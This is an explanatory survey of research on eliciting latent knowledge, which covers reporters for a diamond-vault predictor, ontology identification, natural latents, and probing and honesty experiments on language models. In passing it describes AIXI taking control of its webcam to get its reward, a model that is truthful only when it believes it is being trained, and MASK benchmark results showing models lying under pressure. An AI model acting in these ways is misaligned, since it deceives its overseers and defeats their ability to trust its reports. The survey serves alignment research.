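The calculation is easy once someone supplies the 95% and the 5%. Those figures have to hold even on nights when a trick fools every camera, so footage alone can't provide them. As Demski points out, the observer needs a good account of how training shaped the predictor. It also has to consider the different ways the world might be and already know what "the diamond is there" would mean in each. The proposal therefore assumes that much of the translation problem is already solved. It does give "a good translation" a definite meaning, which Demski says he lacked before.

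His second proposal uses people's own probabilities, carried through with perfect reasoning. If P is the human distribution, the reporter's answer about an event X is

P(X | trace).

The human simulator uses P(X | ω), what a person would conclude from the footage and actions, while Demski's reporter uses what the same person would conclude from the predictor's entire computation, given unlimited time to think about it. Demski argues that nobody could rationally trust any other reporter more, because a person reasoning perfectly would discover any good reasons to trust another reporter and take its advice into account.

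The argument assumes that human starting points are sound enough for unlimited thought to lead to the truth. Demski concedes that the proposal is slightly absurd, since it amounts to telling people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out. The proposal also concerns which reporter deserves trust, and a different reporter might be right more often without anyone having grounds to believe it. A realist would call that reporter better, but Demski thinks it would merely be lucky from the human point of view.

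Demski also considers testing reporters with hypothetical changes. The reporter has to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if, say, the lock had failed, and then answer further questions without being told about the change. Judges compare its answers with what people would expect to follow from a failed lock. This assumes that people's beliefs about causes are a reasonable guide, though the judges can average over several causal theories. An ordinary human simulator fails because it ignores the predictor's reasoning. A modified one passes by writing "the lock has failed" somewhere in the predictor, reading the note each time, and answering as a person who knew about the lock would. Always reading the same place would look suspicious, but Demski leaves open whether a better test could use that fact.

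### From reporters to explanations

Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear view of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on the more general question of whether people can explain what a trained network does at all. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now back as its executive director, sets out a three-stage plan. Researchers would find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better training objective.

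At present, the only way to find out how often a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem is to run it and count. A mechanistic explanation would let researchers derive the figure from how the network works. If they understood why a model's answers are accurate in training, they could also foresee when the accuracy will fail. One of the essay's examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes that someone is training it. This is close to the human simulator in ELK, though the essay doesn't mention ELK by name.

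Christiano also expects explanations to help define objectives by the causes of what people observe. In the vault example, the camera shows a diamond every night. On nights when the owner can trust that the diamond is there, its presence explains the picture. If a plan produced the same picture with a screen or a glass copy, the explanation would be different. This addresses the ELK report's question about the replaced chair without requiring a definition of belief, but it does require some such trusted nights. Christiano says his group has not worked on this part recently because finding explanations at all is probably the harder problem.

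The plan depends on everything a network does having a good explanation, and on finding those explanations being practical. Christiano thinks the first is very likely, as physicists and mathematicians have found good explanations for almost every surprising result in their own fields. He puts the chance of the second at less than even. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a post about difficulties with the search, also defends it by analogy with ordinary training. Before training was shown to work, one could have objected that a network has too few parameters to memorize separately that apples fall and that pears fall, and that there would be no way to determine when to compress such facts into a theory. The analogy is a reason not to dismiss the search on general grounds, but it isn't evidence that the search will succeed.

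Researchers have made some progress on simpler problems. The Alignment Research Center says on its website that 2025 was its fastest year of theoretical progress since at least 2022, and it reports fairly general methods that estimate certain averages by analysis about as well as by sampling. The centre has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights, which are much simpler to analyse than trained ones. Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

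## Arguments and theorems on finding human concepts in a machine's model

To translate directly, a reporter has to match a human concept such as "diamond" to whatever corresponds to it in the predictor's ontology. Researchers call the problem of finding this match *ontology identification*. It also arises for machines that never answer questions. If an owner wants a machine to make or protect diamonds, something in its model has to correspond to diamonds.

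### A machine that wants diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, introduces the problem through a *diamond maximizer*. This machine has unlimited computing power and turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmer could easily describe diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but might not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of or how the machine's model represents them.

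AIXI, the theoretical agent built on Solomonoff induction, shows how hard the second difficulty can be. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take its actions as input and output predicted sensor readings and rewards. We know what a program's output means because it is supposed to match a known signal, such as a webcam's, but we don't know what anything else in the program means. The program might simulate every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for working out how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents. In Arbital's most extreme example, the program simulates a universe where an advanced civilization evolves and predicts the webcam's signal. To count diamonds, someone would have to find the civilization inside the program and then its concept of a diamond, if it had one.

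AIXI can therefore have a goal about its inputs but not about diamonds. If its goal is to see pictures of diamonds, AIXI can succeed by taking control of the webcam.

One remedy is to fix the representation in advance. Arbital describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom has an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

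This would work in a universe of classical atoms, but real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. AIXI-atomic can't consider that possibility. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but it would not count the diamonds in our world.

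Letting the machine believe in quantum physics doesn't help if its goal still counts only 6s. Suppose it is 99% sure that the universe consists of quantum fields and gives a 1% chance to classical atoms. In the quantum universe, its count is zero whatever it does. If N(a) is the amount of diamond it expects from action a in the classical universe, its expected payoff is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × N(a).

The best action is whichever makes N(a) largest, so the machine behaves as if it were certain that the universe is classical.

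A person who learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no general formula for it. Even a person would find some cases unclear. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so a jeweller might accept a crystal of it as diamond, while someone who wanted a stone that isn't radioactive would not. The original definition doesn't determine who is right if its author had never heard of neutrons.

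A machine could also break the link between its goal and its model just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds. According to Arbital, this would probably happen much sooner than a break caused by new physics.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent has an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a better model and a goal defined in its old model no longer has a clear meaning. A goal about sensor readings would keep its meaning, because the sensors stay the same. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

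His proposal covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Let the old model have T₀ and A₀ and the new one T₁ and A₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states r that it maps to:

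U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r).

To choose φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the opposite direction. The two maps are good if each model can stand in for the other. One should be able to start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get what the new model would have predicted:

ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁.

The same should hold with the models swapped. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. A program adjusts φ and ψ to reduce the total.

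In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points, and the best map was as follows:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
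|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal therefore becomes standing in cell 5, as common sense suggests. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give cell 2 a utility of 1 and cell 3 a utility of about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal implied that the middle of a longer corridor was half as good.

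The method doesn't depend on how either model labels its states, so nobody has to understand the new model's variables beforehand. It can also use hidden structure. Suppose the old model of a vault has states called "diamond" and "glass", the new one has states called 1 and 2, and all four look the same on camera. If the stone never changes, the method can't determine which number means "diamond", because both translations fit perfectly. But if both models imply that thieves replace diamonds with glass on 1% of nights and never do the reverse, only one translation fits, because the diamond must be the state that sometimes turns into the other.

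De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. But if a predictor's hidden states are quite unlike a person's, even the best available map might be poor.

### Why a true interpretation is easy to find

Even a perfect fit can be misleading if too many translations achieve it. In "Models and Reality" (1980), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used model theory, the branch of logic that studies *interpretations*, to argue that any theory has many interpretations that make it true. An interpretation specifies which objects a language's names refer to and which its predicates are true of.

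For example, we can reinterpret the sentence "The diamond is behind the lock" so that "diamond" refers to the lock, "lock" refers to the diamond, and "is behind" means "is in front of". The sentence is still true in exactly the same circumstances. If we reinterpret every other word to match, we can't detect the change from any sentence in the language.

*Einleitung* (2025), a German introduction to Putnam's writings, explains that he thought a theory of reference could not settle what words refer to. Such a theory might say that "diamond" refers to diamonds because they cause people to use the word, but the theory would have several interpretations too, as would any further theory added to choose between them. He still considered realism appropriate within a theory, where the use of words is tied to what they refer to. *Einleitung* adds that philosophers dispute whether his use of formal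 logic contributes much to the argument.

A realist can reply that causes connect words to things whether or not anyone has a theory about them. The philosopher Charles Parsons suggests another reply, which *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses in connection with mathematics. In our mother tongue, we can simply use our words to say what they refer to, as in "'Diamond' refers to diamonds". This is a platitude, but it may be all an English-speaking owner needs. It doesn't help her with a predictor, because nobody has a network's patterns of activity as a mother tongue.

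Putnam's argument therefore has a practical counterpart for reporters. Suppose the staff label 10,000 recordings and the predictor's internal activity is different on each. We can interpret "the diamond is there" as true of exactly the patterns of activity that occurred on recordings the staff labeled "diamond there". All 10,000 labels are then true, including any that the staff got wrong. Such an interpretation exists for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ways to label the recordings. A reporter that used this interpretation could faithfully read its answers off the predictor's activity, and the answers would still be worthless as evidence about the diamond. The predictor can't correct a misinterpretation the way a person can correct a translator.

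A list like this wouldn't cover recording 10,001, and writing it down could take around 10,000 bits. More training data and a penalty for complexity would probably eliminate it. But there are also general procedures for constructing interpretations. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of names and predicates, has an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could work out what the staff would say about a new recording and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's activity that made it true. The second step seems contrived, since the reporter already has its answer by then. Still, the example shows that requiring the labels to be true under *some* interpretation hardly constrains the reporter, which has to make them true under the intended one.

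Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result about *causal abstraction*, a method researchers use to explain neural networks. Under this method, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if a suitable function maps between the two. The theorem states that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the function can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear functions, much like the simple probes that found the board in the Othello network. This restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to weigh a function's simplicity against its accuracy.

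Other constraints might single out the intended interpretation. One, used in teleosemantics, is what a variable is for. Another is how the variable came to be there. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. Engineers could examine a predictor throughout its training, note when each new variable appears and which data produced it, and follow the variable as the network grows. This would be difficult if training sometimes reorganized the whole ontology at once.

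### The truth or the predictor's beliefs

The intended interpretation would reveal what the predictor believes, which may not be true. If the predictor mistakes a glass copy for a diamond, a reporter that translates correctly will repeat the mistake. A reporter meant to give the true answer would have to correct such mistakes. Doing that reliably would require more knowledge than the predictor has, and building such a reporter would amount to automating science.

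This is a good reason to treat translation as a separate problem. An accurate translation can also be enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a system is planning a theft, since a plan depends on what the system believes. But an owner who wants to keep her diamond also needs the predictor to be right. The answer she gets is correct only if the reporter matches the predictor and the predictor matches the vault, and neither match depends on what she wants.

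Even then, she could be misled if the predictor's concepts are finer than hers. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a thief had replaced a lump of jadeite with nephrite, a reporter could have truthfully answered that the vault still held jade. A better reporter would have warned its listeners that this answer left out a difference they had no word for.

### Concepts that every good model must contain

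An engineer could avoid some of these difficulties by looking for variables that every good model of the same observations must contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which such variables exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure she could work out the value of her latent variable Λ from the value of Bob's, whichever latent variable he uses.

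Her latent variable has to meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that Λ accounts for the whole connection between the observables, so that once we know its value λ, they are independent:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

*Redundancy* means that either observable is enough to determine Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. In a container of gas at equilibrium, for example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. One can estimate the temperature from either region. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about the other.

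Natural latents guarantee translation because Alice's latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's whenever his also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Once Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, because both equal Λ, and quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they don't vary. Fixing Bob's variable therefore fixes Alice's.

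The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ can't vary with X₂ once X₁ is fixed. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could have used X₂ instead, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two runs, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both runs. If the bias is 0.7, for instance, each run will have about 700 heads.

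The runs are likely to disagree only if the bias is very close to 1/2. A run of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range is about 0.06 wide and has a 6% chance of containing the bias. If the bias is in that range, the majority is uncertain by up to one bit. This suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

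The same bound applies if Bob has no variable for the bias and instead represents a small weight hidden under one face of the coin. As long as his description of the weight accounts for the connection between the runs, he can work out the majority from it nearly as well as Carol can from the bias.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose two unreliable detectors each show "diamond" half the time and agree on 90% of nights. If the latent variable is the first detector's reading, it mediates perfectly, but the second detector leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If the latent is a constant, it is perfectly redundant but leaves 0.53 bits of information shared between the detectors unexplained. Grouping observations often helps. For example, if the detectors make independent errors, the majority of 1,000 readings from one will almost always match the majority of 1,000 from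 the other.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The theorem tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, gives an example in which they don't. A channel transmits million-bit messages. Alice is almost certain that the output always equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

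Alice's and Bob's forecasts differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is tiny for a million-bit message. Each has a natural latent that meets the conditions to within a billionth of a bit under its owner's probabilities. Yet Alice's latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection to explain, so Bob's cannot be translated into Alice's.

Some readers of the post doubted that this was a fault, because a short scientific paper can overturn someone's whole picture of the brain, so we shouldn't expect concepts to survive every small change in the evidence. Alice and Bob could also settle their dispute by sending a single message. The post partly repairs the problem by constructing a different pair of latents that nearly agree on what each value implies about the messages, but the general error bound grows with the number of variables. A related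 post, *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, shows that the problem doesn't arise for a latent that stays natural under any change to the mixture's weights. Such a latent is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture.

Small errors can also hide rare events. If a thief replaces the diamond on 1% of nights, the total uncertainty about whether tonight is one of them is

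−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

This is less than the 0.12-bit error in the coin example, so a guarantee that allows an error that large would hold even if Bob's model contained no information about thefts.

The theorem also shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. The function from Bob's variable to Alice's may be very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason not to search through functions of unlimited complexity. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A proposed translation could at least be checked against the observables, because Alice's variable is also a function of each of them. For example, a translation that swapped "heads" and "tails" would be wrong about nearly every run of flips.

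Bob also needs to have modelled the same observables. In the discussion under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a reader objected that two agents almost never learn from the same data, so one may lack any variable for what the other wants to communicate. The author agreed that the setting is oversimplified. He also mentioned a version in which both agents start from a universal prior, as in Solomonoff induction, and any difference between their priors only adds to the error.

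### Whether capable models converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts converge in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers find concepts that people recognize inside neural networks, and engineers can sometimes merge networks that were trained separately. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a predictor's ontology should become easier to translate as predictors improve.

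The same evidence has another possible explanation. People photograph and write about the things that interest them, and their cameras record the light that human eyes can see. An image model and a language model may have similar concepts of a car because both learned from records that people made of cars. If so, systems that learned only from protein structures or the motion of galaxies could have concepts with no human counterpart.

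A defender of the hypothesis can reply that convergence should appear as the data become more varied, and that a system trained on photographs, proteins and galaxies together would need one model for all of them. But people also designed the instruments that collect those data, and even physicists use different concepts at different scales. Treating light as rays is enough to design a simple lens, but it predicts infinite brightness along the bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool, so a physicist has to use waves there. A system that learned about every scale might end up with different models for different scales.

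Both explanations suggest that a network trained on human records will probably have something like our concept of a diamond. They lead to different predictions about systems trained on very different data, and the networks studied so far provide little evidence about those systems. Convergence also wouldn't make a shared model true, since networks that learned from the same misleading camera could all make the same mistake.

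### Learning the hard cases from the easy ones

Natural latents would make ontology identification easier by giving human and machine models something in common. An opposing argument is that a fully automatic method, trained only on cases that people can label, would have implications too strong to be plausible.

A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and *helpful* if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people labelled. Suppose some method finds a conservative and helpful reporter whenever the predictor has done enough of the relevant computation. Engineers could use it, add the new "yes" cases to the training set, train another predictor and repeat the process. Because each reporter is conservative, a combined reporter that answers "yes" whenever any of them does is conservative too. If suitable predictors are always available,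 the set of "yes" cases can always grow unless it already contains every case where the true answer is "yes".

That would be surprising, because the method would have to extend human concepts to situations nobody had thought about. A dog turned into its mirror image, down to the last molecule, would have working organs but would starve because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirrored diamond, however, would be as good as the original. It seems that a reporter would have to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to judge whether mirroring matters. The engineers' labels concerned only plain factual questions, so they contained no information about those values.

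The weakest step is the claim that the process must eventually cover everything. Suppose people can label 10% of cases, the first new reporter adds another 10%, and each later reporter adds half as much as the one before. Every reporter helps, but people and reporters together never cover more than 30% of cases. Even the argument's supporters do not present it as a proof of impossibility, and they leave open whether the process would reach its end point.

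A useful reporter also may not have to extend concepts so far. Christiano and colleagues ask only about cases with clear answers, so a reporter could decline to say whether a mirrored dog is healthy. A supporter of the argument can reply that knowing when to decline also requires knowing what people value. That may be true of a reporter that answers every clear question and no unclear ones, but a more cautious reporter could decline whenever a case was at all unusual and still detect many ordinary thefts that people would miss. And whether the mirrored dog can digest its food doesn't depend on anyone's values.

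### Which observables count

The definition of a natural latent contains no payoffs, so for a given pair of observables and their probabilities, whether a variable qualifies doesn't depend on what anyone wants. This seems to give a goal-independent criterion for good concepts, although someone still has to choose the observables.

For the vault, one could choose tonight's footage and tomorrow's. The variable "a stone that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal" is then roughly natural, because either night's footage reveals it. The variable "a diamond is on the pedestal" isn't redundant, because glass would produce the same footage. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation only for the first variable.

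Now suppose the observables are the arrangements of atoms in the left and right halves of the stone. Either half alone shows whether the stone is a carbon crystal or glass, and once we know that, the small irregularities in one half reveal little about the other. "Diamond" is now roughly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics allows this choice because observables don't have to be sensor readings. But the guarantee applies only if the predictor and the owner agree about the atoms, and the vault's engineers can't train the predictor on atomic arrangements or check its forecasts against them.

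Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can find some division of the world they agree on, but they don't specify which one, and different divisions lead to different concepts. In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, the author suggests that a cat's genome is a natural latent for that cat's cells, while what cats have in common is a natural latent for all the cats in the world. He expects latents that extend over more of the world to matter to more agents, unless an agent is often near one particular cat. The reader who had raised the question was not convinced that this identifies what matters. A mouse has to avoid cats every time, and the features all cats share may not be the ones it most needs to know about.

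Goals can therefore guide the choice of observables, as they can guide what a model with limited memory should store. A jeweller has reason to look for variables that connect the two halves of a stone, while someone who only wants good footage doesn't. Their interests affect which variables they look for, but not whether a variable is natural for the observables they chose.

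## Experiments on latent knowledge and honesty in language models

The owner of the vault can't test a reporter on the cases that worry her most, because she doesn't know the right answers. Researchers can test similar methods on language models, which already answer questions in words. Anyone with a copy of a model can also inspect its internal activity. Engineers first train such a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage rewards truth directly, so a model's answer may be less accurate than the information in its internal activity.

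An answer can match the facts, match the model's own beliefs, or be useful to whoever asked. Experimenters have judged answers by all three standards, and a method can do well by one and badly by another.

### Looking for truth without labels

People who label training examples pass on their own mistakes, as the vault's staff did when tricks fooled them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns a question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the network's internal activity on each text and trains a linear probe to give each a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the probe's penalty for the question is

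(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that gives every text a probability of 1/2. The total penalty is 0.01 if the probe gives one text 0.9 and the other 0.1, 0.25 if it gives both 0.5, and 1.45 if it gives both 0.9.

A probe could also get a low penalty just by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues adjust the recorded activity so that its average is the same for texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".

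Researchers train the probe without labels, but they evaluate it by how well it agrees with known facts. By that measure, the method was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. Researchers also need known facts to tell whether a high score from the probe means true or false, because a probe that gives every true text 0.1 and every false one 0.9 gets the same penalty as one that does the reverse.

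### Other features with the same structure

The method works only if few features besides truth have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no feature of a question has it. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a penalty of zero. Ten questions allow 1,024 patterns of yes and no, all of which can have zero penalty, so the penalty can't be used to identify the true one.

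A bad solution can exist without anyone arriving at it, as with Putnam's many true interpretations of a theory. A linear probe can't represent every pattern, and training might happen to favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which feature the probes would find.

One experiment tested whether probes trained without labels could classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, they usually classified the reviews correctly. The researchers then randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two simpler methods, which only look for the main groupings in the model's activity, sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search also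 sorted them perfectly by that word on many runs, and whether it did so depended only on the probe's random starting values.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and that opinion was again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Another version described only her general outlook, which implied how she would classify texts about companies. On those texts, almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search predicted her classifications.

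These experiments score the same probe by its agreement with the facts and by its agreement with Alice. When the scores differ, the probe is following whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up, points out that the probing method removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, their endings, and that the next most obvious difference is not necessarily knowledge.

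Farquhar and colleagues planted the distractions themselves, as a defender of the method could point out. On a model trained to follow instructions, an equally clear result required Alice to state her opinion several times. But ordinary text is full of people's opinions, and representing them helps a network predict that text. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to make the same kind of mistake and find a simulation of someone else's knowledge, which is what a human simulator would provide.

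### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built cases where a model's statements differ from the truth in a known way. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on labeled questions without Bob and tested them on questions with Bob.

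The probes usually gave the right answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than the model's false answers and 100% means doing as well as in truthful contexts, the best probe scored 89%. Correctness again means agreement with the facts, but the experiment also shows that a model's internal activity can carry the correct answer even when its output is wrong.

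Labels from truthful contexts helped by identifying the feature that the probe should follow. The design also made success more likely, because the model could already produce the correct answers it needed for everyone except Bob, and the extra training only had to add a rule for when to depart from them. A system that had learned from the start to say what people would believe might not be organized in the same way.

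### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe whose output agrees with the facts may have found what the model believes, or only something correlated with the truth. Economists can elicit people's beliefs by offering bets or by paying forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. They therefore look for beliefs inside the network and propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

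- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Someone interpreting an unknown human language does something similar, by assuming that speakers are right about whether it is raining before asking them about monetary policy.
- *Coherence*: the state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
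- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the state works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model draws on the state in deciding what to say. If researchers alter the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

Probes that meet only one condition can fail badly. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had seen some negations in training. Contrast-consistent search starts from coherence instead, which is also too weak by itself because other properties, such as being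 believed by most Westerners, are nearly as coherent as truth.

The four conditions draw on both criteria. Judging accuracy means comparing a state with the world, as a realist would, but Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy partly for an instrumentalist reason. They want beliefs to explain why a model performs well, and if its errors made no difference to its performance, they see little point in calling the state a belief. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, which would allow for a model trained on systematically false text, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

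The case for uniformity is openly practical. A network that tracked the truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a new subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of such variation, because the direction that separates true from false statements in a network's activity can differ even between sentences about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and expect better methods to find more of it.

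Under these conditions, the quality of our instruments affects which of a model's states count as beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If a state counts as the belief that a stone is a diamond, it is false if the stone is glass, much as in teleosemantics. A realist may still dislike the dependence on instruments, but it is a smaller problem than it seems.

Some critics deny that a language model could have beliefs, on the grounds that it only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but people track the truth on some subjects because doing so helped them reproduce. There is a further dispute about whether a model's states refer to things in the world. Søgaard (2025) distinguishes five positions on this question in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* and defends a sixth.

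### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* measures a model's beliefs without looking inside the model. It has about 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition, such as one stating the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms and count a consistent answer as its belief. They also give it a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass.

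The benchmark scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. A model that gives the correct figure of 11.4% in neutral conditions and then writes 5% in the press statement is accurate but has lied.

In tests of 30 models available in early 2025, no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. These are the rates of lying for some of them:

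| Model | Cases in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

A model can rarely lie and still not be honest most of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and was honest in at most 46%, so in more than a quarter of cases it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The benchmark's headline honesty score is 1 minus the rate of lying, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

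Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with training computation was 0.87 for accuracy (1 would mean identical orderings) and −0.60 for honesty. A test that only checked answers against facts would have made the larger models look more honest because they were more accurate.

The scores depend on another language model's judgment of what each response asserts. On 150 examples that the researchers also judged by hand, their judgments matched the model's 86.4% of the time. Small differences in score between the tested models may therefore reflect errors by the judging model.

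The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that a model writing a misleading press statement was following instructions or playing a part rather than lying, so they avoided obviously fictional settings and requests with no consequences. They also report that, when asked afterwards, models acknowledged having lied. This supports the claim that the models lied, but the evidence comes from the same models whose honesty is in question.

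A more serious difficulty is that the benchmark defines belief as what a model says when nothing pushes it to lie. If a model gave the same false answer in neutral conditions and under pressure, the benchmark would count it as an honest mistake. It can't distinguish a reporter that says what it believes from one that always says what people would believe. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a way of making models more honest, describes one group of examples that partly avoids the problem. In these, private instructions encourage the model to give the user a false account but also state the relevant facts, so nobody has to ask the model what it believes.

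### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can also know what a model believes by training the belief into it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers could recover the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal activity.

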